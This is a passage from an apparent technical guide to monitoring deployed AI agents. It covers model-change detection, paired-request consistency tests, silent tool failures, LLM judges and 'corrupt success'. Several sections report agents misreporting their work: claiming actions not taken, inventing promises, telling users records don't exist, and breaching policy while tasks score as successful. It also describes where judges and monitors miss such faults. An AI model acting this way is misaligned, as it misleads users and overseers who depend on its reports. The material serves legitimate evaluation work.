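Proxy goal convergence is harder to find because the outputs may be exactly what the agent's operators asked for. Pandey describes a ranking system that was supposed to show relevant and useful content but learned from clicks. It showed more sensational and repetitive items, people clicked on them, and the next round of training reinforced the pattern. The click rate rose while retention and trust declined. Detecting this took several weeks and drew on retention figures, internal reviews and an analysis showing that heavily clicked items didn't have high long-term value.

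Output counts could have shown the shift towards sensational items, but not that it was bad for users, since a similar shift might follow a change in what people want. To judge whether it was bad for them, evaluators need to see what happens later.

For the access agent, the proxy might be the number of complaints. People complain when they are refused access but usually not when they are wrongly given it, so an agent that learns to avoid complaints will tend to admit too many people. The monitor would show more approvals, but the company might mistake this for an improvement. To find out whether the approvals were correct, it would have to follow up a random sample and check whether those people were entitled to access and whether anyone misused it.

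The link between a proxy and the real goal can also break after a company has checked it. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) examines teams that release a new version without a live experiment when its test scores are good enough. Test scores can't reveal a break that affects only the versions released this way, and neither can experiments on other versions. In one simulated break, a monitor of the live experiments raised an alarm in 1.7% of runs. The paper proposes measuring real outcomes for some of the releases that skipped the experiment, and a low rate of these audits can be enough when there are many releases.

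### Detecting a change in a hosted model

Many companies build agents on a model they rent through an API, and the provider may change the model without telling them. A company with query access to the model can choose prompts whose outputs are unusually sensitive to such changes.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents B3IT, a method for detecting changes to a model using prompts on which its most likely first tokens (words or parts of words) are practically tied. At the lowest randomness setting, a model usually gives the same first token every time, but on these prompts it switches between the tied ones. Even a slight change to the model tends to break the tie. B3IT records 50 replies to each of five such prompts and later sends each prompt three more times to see whether the replies still vary in the same way.

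B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 (0.5 is guessing) on deliberately altered versions of nine open models. Hourly checks cost an estimated $2.20 a year. The next-best method that used only output tokens, a variant of the test in *Model Equality Testing* (2024), reached 0.61. That test compares samples of whole replies from two sources.

Chauvin and colleagues also checked 53 commercial endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a model) every day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI, one of the providers, confirmed one of these in its public changelog, which showed that it had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one.

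With only three replies per prompt, an unchanged model with a two-way tie gives three identical replies a quarter of the time, which looks like a broken tie. The researchers therefore averaged over the prompts and counted a change only if it lasted at least four days. This makes false alarms rarer but delays detection.

Some APIs also return the log probability of each token, which provides more information than the reply alone. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" and compared the average log probabilities of the first token of the reply over time. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year, but only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities.

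Over more than four months, this method found 37 suspected changes on 189 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. The researchers had no independent record to check most of them against. Two of the providers they contacted didn't reply, and two others declined to give details, though one of these said it made changes regularly. The method also can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software.

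A provider might send only some requests to a cheaper model. This is hard to detect because honest providers' replies also differ, depending on their randomness settings and default instructions. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, presents a test that calculates how surprising each reply would be if it came from the advertised model. The test then corrects for shifts that affect the whole batch and counts the replies that remain very surprising. It requires the advertised model's weights, so it doesn't work for closed models.

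The test's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on 26 honest endpoints. When 10% of 200 requests went to a substitute model, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, the test never detected 10% substitution and detected 25% substitution only 7% of the time.

An auditor can also keep testing until the evidence is strong enough. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes a sequential test whose false-alarm rate stays at or below 5% no matter when the auditor stops. When a substitute answered 30% of requests, the test needed about 28 requests on average to detect a model of a different size from the same family, and about 68 to detect a distinct model. It almost never detected a change in only the randomness setting within 200 requests.

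All these tests assume that the provider treats test prompts like any others. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) points out that a reseller could recognise some test prompts and send only those to the advertised model. Its method therefore tests each prompt separately and combines the results so that strong evidence from a few prompts can still count.

These methods are useful to the company that runs the access agent, since it can query the rented model directly. Santos's employer can only submit access requests, and a reply that always begins "We can't open" reveals little about the model's first token. *AgentProv* (2026) tests agents more directly by comparing which tools they choose, but the auditor has to see the tool calls.

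A detected change may also be harmless. B3IT detected a single step of additional training with an AUC of 0.87, but such a step might not alter any access decision. After an alarm, the company still has to run its fixed set of access requests to find out whether the decisions changed.

### How Anthropic missed three bugs

Providers can have trouble detecting changes in their own systems. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs that made some Claude replies worse in August and September 2025. From 5 August, a routing error sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. Two more bugs followed on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English prompts, and the other could make a model drop the most likely next token.

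On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made the routing error much more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Anthropic deployed a routing fix on 4 September, a month after the error began.

Anthropic says its evaluations didn't capture the problem users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The bugs also had different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, the company didn't immediately connect them with that day's traffic change.

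A similar bug in the access agent would be hard to detect from output counts in its early stage. Suppose it affected 0.8% of requests and turned every approval among them into a refusal. The approval rate would fall from 78% to 77.4%, and by the formula above, the evaluator would need about 70,000 requests in each window to detect the change reliably. If the bug affected 16% of requests, the rate would fall to 65.5%, and about 200 requests in each window would be enough.

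An overall rate also doesn't show how unevenly such a bug affects people. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, the follow-ups were likely to go there too, so some users had a much worse experience than the average suggests. Separate counts for each client firm could reveal this sooner. For the same reason, test requests should come from several accounts and sessions, since a single session might reach only healthy servers. Anthropic said it would develop more sensitive evaluations and run them continuously on its production systems.

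In spring 2026, Anthropic had another incident that tests of the model alone would have missed. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints to three changes in the products built around the model; the API was unaffected. One change was a new instruction to keep final responses to 100 words unless a task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had found no decline, but a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop on one test, and Anthropic removed the instruction. Counting words per reply would probably have shown that replies got shorter, but not that the code got worse.

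## Testing whether equivalent requests get the same decision

An agent can give different decisions on the same request depending on which surface (an entry point such as a web page or an API) receives it, even when output counts on every surface are normal. In a paired-request test, the evaluator checks for this by sending the same request through each surface and comparing the decisions. Comparing the surfaces' overall approval rates isn't enough, because people who use the web page may ask for different things than software that uses the API.

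In the access service that Pandey describes, the web page and the API gave different answers about whether a user had access to a resource, yet each performed acceptably when the team examined it alone. Measuring the accuracy of each separately doesn't show how often their decisions differ. Suppose each decides 95% of requests correctly. Their decisions never differ if both are wrong on the same requests, but differ 10% of the time if they are wrong on different ones.

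Pandey attributes the disagreement to the service not converting requests into a common format before they reached the model. As a result, decisions varied with how a request was structured, whether it included optional fields and what context the service retrieved.

### Running the test

The test has four steps:

1. Write each request in every surface's format.
2. Have people confirm that the versions mean the same thing.
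3. Send each version several times.
4. Sort all the replies into decisions by the same rule and compare them.

Maria Santos might type "I need to open the payments ledger" into the web page, while the API version has separate fields for her client number, the ledger and the type of access. She doesn't specify in her sentence whether she wants to read the ledger or edit it. If the API field is set to "edit", the requests aren't equivalent, and different decisions may be right. Two people who know the access policy should compare the versions independently, and they can also write down the correct decision.

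A language model can write the different versions of a request, but it may change the meaning. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on 15 models and had GPT-4o rephrase the tasks. In one of their sample rewrites, a customer who "would like to depart after 11 AM" becomes one who wants "nothing before 11 AM". If the only flight leaves at 10:30, a good agent might offer it to the first customer but not to the second. Their filter, which removed formatting artefacts and very short rewrites, wouldn't catch this change.

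Stricter checks can discard a lot of material. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tested choices such as whether to shelter a dog or a watercolour from the rain first. It dropped 23 of 285 rewrites after checking their meaning, constraints, English and change in wording. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for hidden influences on hiring, loan and admission decisions by changing one attribute of an application at a time. A language-model judge rejected 42% of the attributes they had planned to test because the edits also changed something else.

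It also helps to include edits that obviously shouldn't matter. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) tested a purchasing agent with 24 paraphrases of an instruction and 8 "placebo" edits, which changed only details such as clause order or filler words. If placebo edits change decisions as often as switching the surface does, the surface may not be the cause.

The evaluator has to keep everything except the surface the same when sending the requests. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, compared ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with the corresponding APIs. They turned off memory and chat history, started each trial in a fresh browser profile and submitted matching prompts within seconds of each other, so that drift over time wouldn't look like a difference between surfaces. The evaluator must also reset the access agent's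 test account after every run, because an approval through the web page might give Santos access before the API request arrives.

### The agreement rate and Pandey's score

Let R be the set of equivalent pairs and d(r) the decision on request r. Pandey's agreement rate is

AR = (number of pairs in R with d(rᵢ) = d(rⱼ))/(number of pairs in R).

The framework's consistency score is this rate multiplied by the average similarity between paired requests. A separate model turns each request into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and similarity is the cosine of the angle between a pair's two embeddings.

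An agent that gives the same decision on 98% of pairs, with an average similarity of 0.80, scores 0.98 × 0.80 = 0.784. An agent that gives the same decision on only 80% of pairs, with an average similarity of 0.98, gets the same score, even though its decisions differ within a pair ten times as often.

Similarity depends on the test requests, not the agent, so an evaluator could raise the score just by choosing pairs with closer wording. The evaluator most needs to test pairs that look very different but ask for the same thing, such as a sentence and a set of API fields.

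Pandey's consistency flag depends on the agreement rate alone, so it avoids this problem. But the framework also lets a low score block a release, and with a threshold of 0.8 it would block the agent with 98% agreement. Reporting the agreement rate by itself is better. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) lists consistency across equivalent inputs among its standard measures, and it also keeps those measures separate instead of combining them into one score.

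Similarity could still help find candidate pairs in a log of requests. People would have to check that the paired requests are equivalent, since "read the payments ledger" and "edit the payments ledger" differ by only one word but describe different actions.

### Separating surface effects from chance

An agent may also make different decisions when the same request comes through the same surface twice. *WatchPoint* (2026) measured this with coding agents at the lowest randomness setting. Between two identical sets of runs, 11.5% of 980 tasks switched between pass and fail with one model, and 12.7% of 820 tasks did with another. If the access agent varied this much, its decisions through the web page and the API would often differ even if the surface had no effect.

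Repeated runs make it possible to separate the two. Suppose the agent approves a request with probability p on the web page and q on the API, and its runs are independent. Two runs agree if both approve or both refuse, so the chances of agreement are:

| Runs compared | Chance of agreement | If p = 0.9 and q = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Two on the web page | p² + (1 − p)² | 82% |
| Two on the API | q² + (1 − q)² | 58% |
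| One on each | pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) | 66% |

The average of the first two rows is 1 − p − q + p² + q², and the last row is 1 − p − q + 2pq. Subtracting the second expression from the first leaves p² − 2pq + q², which is (p − q)². Therefore,

cross-surface agreement = average within-surface agreement − (p − q)².

In the example, the average within-surface agreement is 70%. Subtracting the squared difference, 0.2² = 0.04, gives a cross-surface agreement of 66%. An evaluator who saw only the 66% might attribute all 34 points of disagreement to the surfaces, when they account for only 4. Over many requests, the gap between within-surface and cross-surface agreement is the average of (p − q)².

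In *Challenges of Auditing*, Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison for health advice. They sent 50 patients' questions to ChatGPT and to OpenAI's API, three times each. With web search on, only 10.9% of the web pages cited by either a ChatGPT answer or an API answer were cited by both. But the overlap was only 17–18% even between two answers from ChatGPT or two from the API, so most of the variation in sources would have occurred without switching between them. Answers from ordinary ChatGPT and from its health mode overlapped in clinical content about as much as repeated answers within each mode, so the study found no clear effect of the mode on that content.

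### Comparing approval rates

In the example above, a 20-point difference in approval rates lowers agreement by only 4 points, so approval rates are the more sensitive measure. With a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection, an evaluator needs about 60 runs on each surface to tell 90% approval from 70%. Detecting the same effect by comparing 70% agreement with 66% takes about 2,100 pairs of each kind, with fresh runs for every pair.

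The advantage disappears if the agent always makes the same decision on a given surface, because p and q are then each 0 or 1, and squaring their difference doesn't shrink it.

Overall approval rates also miss differences that cancel out. For example, Santos's requests might be approved more often through the web page than through the API, while a colleague's are approved more often through the API by the same amount. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) found the same effect in repeated runs. Results varied on 18% to 46% of 50 tasks, depending on the model, but the average change over all tasks was close to zero because some scores rose and others fell.

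The evaluator should therefore also compare approval rates request by request. Averaging the squared observed differences would exaggerate the effect when there are few runs. For example, if both surfaces approve every request with probability 0.8 and the evaluator makes five runs on each, the squared difference will average 0.064, even though the true difference is 0. The gap between within-surface and cross-surface agreement doesn't have this bias, provided that each within-surface pair uses two different runs. This gap can reveal effects that raise approval rates for some requests and lower them for others. The difference in overall approval rates is the better check for whether one surface is generally stricter.

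With only one run per version, McNemar's test can still detect whether one version tends to be approved more often. It uses only the pairs with different decisions and compares how many go each way. Suppose the access agent approves 30 requests only on the web page and 12 only on the API. If neither were stricter, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. Arcuschin and colleagues used this test on up to 2,500 applications for each attribute. In two of seven models, a more formal tone raised loan approvals by 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points, an effect that would be hard to notice in individual cases.

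### How many requests to test

To estimate an agreement rate of around 90% to within 3 points, with 95% confidence, an evaluator needs about

n = 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1/0.03² = 384

pairs. These should come from 384 different requests that resemble the agent's real traffic, because running one request 384 times would only measure consistency on that request. If all 384 pairs agree, the true disagreement rate could still be as high as 0.8%.

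When the number of runs is fixed, testing more requests is usually more useful than repeating each one many times. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found that models got the same pass-or-fail result on all five runs of a coding problem about 80% of the time. For the median model, even unlimited repeats would narrow the confidence interval by only about 14%. An evaluator with 1,600 runs to divide between two surfaces could therefore send 400 requests twice through each surface, which is enough to correct for chance. Sending 40 requests twenty times through each would take the same number of runs but cover far fewer situations.

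### Sensitivity to wording and format

Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times on two benchmarks, one for customer service and one for general research tasks. They measured consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. In their illustration, an airline agent approves a refund on three of five identical attempts, which gives (2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 0.04 out of a possible 1. The score rescales the chance that two runs agree, which is 52% when p = 0.6, barely above the 50% expected from coin tosses. Using only five runs somewhat overstates consistency, because an agent that succeeded at random half the time would average 0.2 instead of 0. Even so, consistency was low across all the models.

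Rabanser and colleagues found that most of the leading models lost little accuracy when a customer-service request was rephrased, but several lost a lot when a research task was rephrased. They suggest that customer-service tools give a model fewer ways to go wrong, whereas a small misreading of a research question can lead to a completely different search. An access agent with a fixed order of steps is closer to the customer-service case.

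Changes to the format of tools and data, such as renamed fields or different date styles, had little effect on most models. This is encouraging for a service that receives both sentences and structured fields, but the measure divides total accuracy after the change by total accuracy before it. An agent that got ten tasks newly wrong and ten others newly right would therefore have a perfect score. The measure for rephrased requests has the same weakness, so neither can replace an agreement rate.

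Other studies disagree about how much wording matters. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that rephrasing a prompt moved the scores of tool-calling agents more than rerunning the same prompt did. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* found no statistically reliable shift in any of four models' choices after screening the rewrites. Sensitivity to wording seems to depend on the model and the task, so a company can't assume that a result from another system applies to its own.

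*Accept or Deny?* (Azime, Kanubala and colleagues, 2025) may be the closest published parallel to the access agent's two formats. It tested ten open models on the same loan applications in several formats, including JSON (a structured format common in APIs) and ordinary sentences such as "A 32-year-old female is applying for a loan". The format significantly affected the quality of the decisions and their fairness to men and women, and no format was best for every model and country. These were older models, and none beat a simple statistical model on the JSON applications, so newer models may be less sensitive to format.

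### Differences between APIs and applications

Wang and colleagues sent identical prompts from nine benchmarks to seven chatbot systems and their APIs in spring 2026, five times each. Accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the APIs than through the chatbots. Repeats also agreed more often through the APIs, 96.9% of the time compared with 94.8%. The largest gap for a ChatGPT model was 19 points, on a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns.

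The 3.4-point average gap is consistent with very different drops in agreement between paired decisions. If every request were 3.4 points less likely to get a correct answer in the application, cross-surface agreement would fall by only about 0.1 points. It would fall by 3.4 points if 3.4% of requests always got a correct answer through the API and always a wrong one in the application. Only results for individual requests can distinguish these cases.

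The gap can also change which model looks better. On a test of social bias, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% vs. 91.5%) but lower in ChatGPT (90.8% vs. 93.9%). A company that tested models through an API could therefore choose the worse one for its web page.

Differences between surfaces can also change over time. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) measured how strongly models endorsed a pseudo-scientific claim. In November 2025, Grok 4.1 Fast scored about 75 through the API and 72 on the web. Three months later, its API score was still about 75, but its web score was close to zero. GPT-4.1 also endorsed the claim more through the API, but Gemini 3 Pro endorsed it more on the web, so neither surface was generally more permissive. A paired test needs repeating after any change to either surface, and occasionally when no change has been announced.

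### Correct decisions and causes

A paired test requires query access to every surface, so Santos's employer could probably test the web page and the API but not a batch job that the access company runs internally. Matching requests in a log is a weaker substitute because a customer's contract or risk score may have changed between requests.

High agreement also doesn't make the decisions correct. If the access agent always picks the wrong Maria Santos, it will refuse her through both surfaces, and the decisions will always agree. Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, ran an early-stage auditing system 220 times and found that every run had the same fault in how the system's parts fitted together, so repeating the runs could not have exposed it as an inconsistency. The agreement rate also can't show which surface is right when two disagree.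 If the people who check equivalence also write down the correct decision, the evaluator can use the same runs to measure each surface's accuracy.

The cause of a disagreement is harder to find. Suppose the service approves Santos's request through the web page but refuses it through the API. The format may have affected the model's decision, an optional field may have been empty in the API request, or the service may have retrieved different documents for each request. With query access, the evaluator can fill in the empty field and resend the API request several times. If the approval rate then matches the web page's, the missing field is probably responsible. If not, the evaluator has to guess the cause, because they can't see what the service retrieved.

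Wang and colleagues ran into this limit. Chat applications add hidden instructions to the user's prompt, so the researchers added publicly circulated versions of these instructions to their API requests. This made the API's answers vary about as much as the application's, but the average accuracy gap between the two, ignoring direction, only fell from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Adjusting the randomness settings didn't significantly change accuracy. The researchers also couldn't confirm that the application and the API used the same model version.

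With access to the model's inputs, the access company can compare everything the model received in the two runs and then swap one part at a time. For example, it could give the API run the documents from the web run and leave the rest unchanged. Changing several parts at once would make it unclear which one affected the decision. *DelegationBench* (2026), which tests when agents ask before acting, ran the same 48 scenarios in two settings that differed in three ways: the response format, whether the model saw the proposed action, and whether it had to write the tool call itself. Any of the three could explain a difference in results between the settings.

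## Checking tool calls and required procedure

Comparing decisions across surfaces can't reveal a fault that leaves the decision unchanged. Suppose the access agent lets Maria Santos open a shared folder she is entitled to open. She gets the same reply even if the agent skipped its contract check, read last month's copy of her profile, or ran short of time and used a simpler model. These are silent faults, which occur during a run but leave the task's outcome correct. They matter because the same fault could let someone open a folder they aren't entitled to open.

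### Stale data and rushed decisions

In the profile-service incident that Pandey describes, the service had begun to time out occasionally, and the system filled the gaps with cached or default values. The eligibility rules treated these values as complete, which caused a small rise in wrong approvals for one group of requests. The team could detect the problem only by comparing changes in the decisions with the periods when the service was slow.

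In another incident, a decision pipeline had to answer within 100 to 150 milliseconds. When heavy traffic slowed its data services, a timeout switched it to a fallback that skipped some of the data and used a simpler model. Decisions became more generic and sometimes wrong. Measuring response times from outside would not have revealed this, because the fallback was designed to keep replies on time.

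Pandey measures both problems with one score. A partial call is one that returns incomplete data in a valid format, and the partial response rate is

PRR = (number of partial calls)/(number of all calls).

The latency-quality correlation, ρ, shows whether decisions get worse when tools get slower. It is the Pearson correlation between the drop in decision quality and the tools' 95th-percentile response time, which is the time within which 95% of calls finish. The tool score combines the two:

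score = 1 − PRR × (1 + max(ρ, 0)).

Evaluators can get the state and response time of each call from tool records, but not from final outputs. To assess the quality of the agent's decisions, they need other evidence, such as how often staff overrule it.

Pandey tested the score on 200 simulated tool calls to a profile service that deteriorates over four stages. The last column below gives the correlation that each published score implies, which Pandey doesn't report.

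| Stage | Partial responses | Accuracy | Tool score | Implied ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, baseline | 4% | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| 2, early | 22% | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| 3, moderate | 40% | 0.85 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| 4, severe | 58% | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.53 |

The score triggers an alarm in stage 2, when partial responses pass 20% and accuracy has fallen by only one point. Even in stage 4 of this synthetic data, accuracy is three points below the baseline. The unreported correlation accounts for much of the drop in the score. Based on the partial response rate alone, the four scores would be 0.96, 0.78, 0.60 and 0.42.

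A more serious problem with the formula is that failed calls don't lower the score. If the service in stage 4 crashed and every call failed, there would be no partial responses and the score would rise to the maximum of 1. Because the formula multiplies the correlation by the partial response rate, the score without partial responses is 1 however closely bad decisions follow slow tools. This could easily happen with the fallback in the second incident, since skipped calls aren't counted. It would be better to report the rates of partial, failed and skipped calls separately, alongside the correlation.

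### Tool calls that only look successful

Counting partial responses requires recognising them, and the status a tool returns isn't enough for that. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) searched a commercial database for vice presidents at companies with 51 to 200 employees, writing the filters in different ways. All of these searches returned a success status, but their results differed. With the vendor's own codes, "vp" and "51,200", the search returned 28,417 people. With "vice_president" it returned none. With the range written as "51-200", it returned 160,884 people, the same number as with no size filter, so the server had evidently ignored the filter.

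Comparing the results with those of an unfiltered search is a useful test, because if they are identical, the filter probably did not work. The test works best on large result sets, since a working filter may remove nothing from a short list.

Li and colleagues sent 219 altered requests to services from 27 vendors. When a service published its allowed values in a form that software could check, all 111 invalid requests produced an error. When a service described the values only in prose, 44 of 61 failed without an error. The researchers have ties to Monid, whose gateway they used to reach the services. Monid's software raised 110 of the 111 errors, so the result shows the value of checking requests against published rules more than any difference between vendors.

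Agents seldom notice such failures. In 94 runs where a search returned no results, the agents tried another value in only 12% and never recovered the missing records. In 41% of the runs, they told the user that no such records existed.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RITE*, compared silent errors with open ones by giving ten models the same partly completed e-commerce tasks, in which one tool call returned a correct result, returned a plausible but wrong one, or openly failed. The models completed 72% to 83% of tasks with the correct result, 51% to 56% with the open failure, and 28% to 40% with the wrong value. They detected the wrong value in 21% to 34% of runs. These results give some support to Pandey's focus on partial responses, but open failures also reduced completion enough that the score should include them.

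Among runs in which a model noticed the error, 66% succeeded if the model called the tool again and 39% if it didn't. The test was designed so that a second call could return the right value, but a real service with a lasting fault might not return it.

Zhang and colleagues excluded outdated values from their test because an agent can't recognise them without dated evidence. For the same reason, someone evaluating the access agent needs the date of each profile.

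Automatic checks can catch some wrong tool results. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) describes SilentGuard, software that checks every tool result before the agent uses it. SilentGuard learns some checks from correct responses. If a learned check has held for n correct responses, SilentGuard estimates its false-alarm rate as 1/(n + 2). For example, a rule that every profile contains a contract status would have an estimated rate of 1% after 98 correct profiles. When a result fails a check, SilentGuard withholds the suspect values if the check's estimated rate is low enough, and otherwise passes them to the agent with a warning.

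### Measuring whether a judge detects faults

Checking each tool result doesn't show whether the agent made the right calls in the right order. Companies often ask a language model to judge this, and Mohammadi used the simulated support desk to measure how well such judges work.

The test had 400 runs. A script that always follows the procedure produced 100 clean runs. Another program made 300 faulty runs, 50 for each of six faults, by changing one step of a correct run and replaying it. Mohammadi gave the runs to two judges based on the same open model, a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. The reply-only judge saw the customer's request and the final reply. The step judge saw every step and had instructions to check each against the procedure.

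Mohammadi's main measure is paired discrimination:

paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean originals flagged.

Paired discrimination is 1 for a judge that flags every faulty run and none of the originals, and 0 for a judge that flags both equally often. In the table, the percentage is the judge's recall, the share of faulty runs it flagged, and the number in brackets is its paired discrimination.

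| Fault | Outcome still right? | Reply unchanged? | Reply-only judge | Step judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | Yes | Yes | 34% (0) | 100% (1.00) |
| Requests the policy for an invented product | Yes | Yes | 34% (0) | 100% (1.00) |
| Refunds without checking eligibility | Only for full-price refunds | Yes | 74% (0) | 100% (1.00) |
| Refunds an unauthorised amount | No | Yes | 76% (0) | 100% (1.00) |
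| Stops before finishing the task | No | No | 100% (0.66) | 96% (0.96) |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Yes | No | 50% (0.16) | 18% (0.18) |

For the first four faults, the reply-only judge received the same text for the faulty run and its clean original, so it could not tell them apart. It still flagged 34% to 76% of the faulty runs. Recall alone could therefore mislead readers into thinking that the judge detected three quarters of unauthorised refunds.

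Recall was high because the judge often flagged certain kinds of correct reply. It flagged 13 of 17 clean full-price refunds, 10 of 17 clean refunds with a restocking fee, and 10 of 16 clean runs in which the customer had already received a refund. It flagged none of the other 50 clean runs. The program could introduce a skipped eligibility check or a wrong amount only where a refund was due, and those were the cases where the judge flagged clean runs most often. When Mohammadi repeated the test with a newer version of the software that runs the model, recall on these four faults fell to between 20% and 26%, and paired discrimination was still zero.

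The reply-only judge had low paired discrimination even when silent faults were separated from those that spoil the outcome. It flagged 84% of the runs with a wrong outcome, with a paired discrimination of 0.39, and 45% of the runs with a silent fault, with a paired discrimination of 0.05.

### What a flag is worth

Three quarters of Mohammadi's runs were faulty, far more than a company would expect in practice. Suppose instead that 5% of 1,000 runs are faulty. The reply-only judge flagged 61.3% of all faulty runs and 33% of clean ones, so it would flag about 31 of the 50 faulty runs and 314 of the 950 clean ones. The share of its flags that are correct, called precision, would be

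31/(31 + 314) = 0.09.

Staff would have to read about eleven flagged runs to find one real fault. For faults that leave the reply unchanged, the flags are worth even less. The judge flags these at the same rate r as comparable clean runs, so its precision is

0.05r/(0.05r + 0.95r) = 0.05,

the same as picking runs at random.

The step judge flagged 86% of faulty runs and none of the 100 clean ones. At these rates, if 5% of 1,000 runs were faulty, it would catch about 43 of the 50 faulty runs with no false alarms. But 100 clean runs are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 3.6%, which would mean 34 false alarms and a precision of about 0.55.

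A smaller model, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, flagged 397 of the 400 runs when Mohammadi gave it the step judge's task. Its recall of 99% was the highest of any judge, but it also flagged every clean run, and its paired discrimination was about zero. A company can easily catch this mistake by testing a judge on some runs already known to be correct.

### Instructions, rules and real runs

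The step judge's advantage came partly from its instructions, although no instruction helped when the model could not see the steps. When Mohammadi showed the model every step but asked it to judge only the reply, its paired discrimination on the first four faults fell from 1.00 to 0.69. It still flagged every refund with a missing check or a wrong amount, but it flagged only 6 of the 50 runs in which the agent looked up the order twice.

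The step judge was also poor at checking the reply. It flagged an invented voucher all 8 times, but only 1 of 42 other invented promises. In one run, the agent told a customer it had cancelled a subscription that wasn't in the records. The judge confirmed that each step followed the procedure and reported no fault, with a stated confidence of 0.92. A separate check that compares each claim in the reply with the tool results might catch such promises, but Mohammadi didn't test one.

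Simple rules can check some procedures without a language model. Mohammadi wrote eight, including one that required a passed eligibility check before any refund. They caught every fault of four types with no false alarms, but missed the repeated lookups and the invented promises. A ninth rule, which required the script's exact order of steps, caught all the repeated lookups. But when a model ran the desk in place of the script, this rule flagged 27 of the 47 runs that the first eight had passed, mostly because the agent escalated a case more than once. A rule should require only what the procedure needs, since an agent may have several acceptable ways to do a task.

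Rules also help when an answer depends on evidence the agent should have looked up. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) describes a case in which two language-model judges scored an answer at least 0.85 out of 1, although the agent had never retrieved the document the answer depended on. A rule that compared the required document with the recorded tool calls gave the answer 0.

Mohammadi's inserted faults may not resemble the ones that agents make. A model operated the desk in 60 runs. The eight rules flagged 13 of them, and in all 13 the agent had stopped too early. The reply-only judge caught 11 of these but also flagged 18 of the other 47 runs. The step judge caught only 6 and flagged 4 of the other 47. Many of the missed runs ended with a reply that sounded like a resolution, a pattern absent from the inserted faults. A company should therefore include faults from its own agent when it tests a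 judge.

### Successes that break the rules

Agents often breach procedure even when they get the right result. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call this corrupt success. They ran three models on the airline and retail tasks of tau-bench, a simulated customer-service benchmark that judges success largely by the final state of a database. Depending on the model and the domain, between 27% and 78% of the successful runs contained a violation.

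Their four main checks compare what the agent said and did with the policy and the records. In the examples below, a customer wants to move a $200 flight, and the airline charges $50 for the change.

| Check | What it compares | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Policy compliance | The agent's actions with the policy | Changing the flight before the customer confirms |
| Policy faithfulness | Statements about the policy with the policy itself | Saying that the change is free |
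| Execution consistency | Actions the agent claims with its tool calls | Saying that it has changed the flight without doing so |
| Data faithfulness | Facts in the agent's messages with the tools' results | Giving the original fare as $150 |

An evaluator can check policy faithfulness with only the agent's messages and the written policy. The other checks generally require records of the tool calls, their results or both.

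Counting violations can also change which model scores best. On the retail tasks, Mistral Large 3 succeeded in 68% of runs and Kimi K2 Thinking in 61%. When Cao and colleagues counted only successes without a violation, Kimi led 27% to 16%.

The percentages also count cases where the agent didn't follow the customer's wishes or left a question unanswered. These made up only 2% to 11% of the violations in the airline runs, so they don't explain the high totals.

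The larger uncertainty is that a language model, GPT-5, decided what counted as a violation, including in its own runs. Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline successes that it flagged and confirmed about 94% of them. This suggests few false alarms, but reading only flagged runs doesn't show how many violations GPT-5 missed. The simulator also caused some violations. In one run, the simulated customer agreed to a new booking and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent could not make the booking it had promised.

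The share of corrupt successes also depends on how strict the rules are. In *Continuous Process-Level Evaluation for Evolving Enterprise AI Agent Skills* (2026), 151 of 164 runs that passed all seven final-state checks broke at least one rule about the steps. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined runs with perfect scores on tau2-bench, tau-bench's successor. One common violation was messaging the customer and calling a tool at the same time, which the instructions forbade. In other runs, the agent did arithmetic itself instead of using the required calculator. Neither violation is as serious as issuing a refund without checking eligibility, so a monitor should count violations separately for each rule.

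### False claims of success

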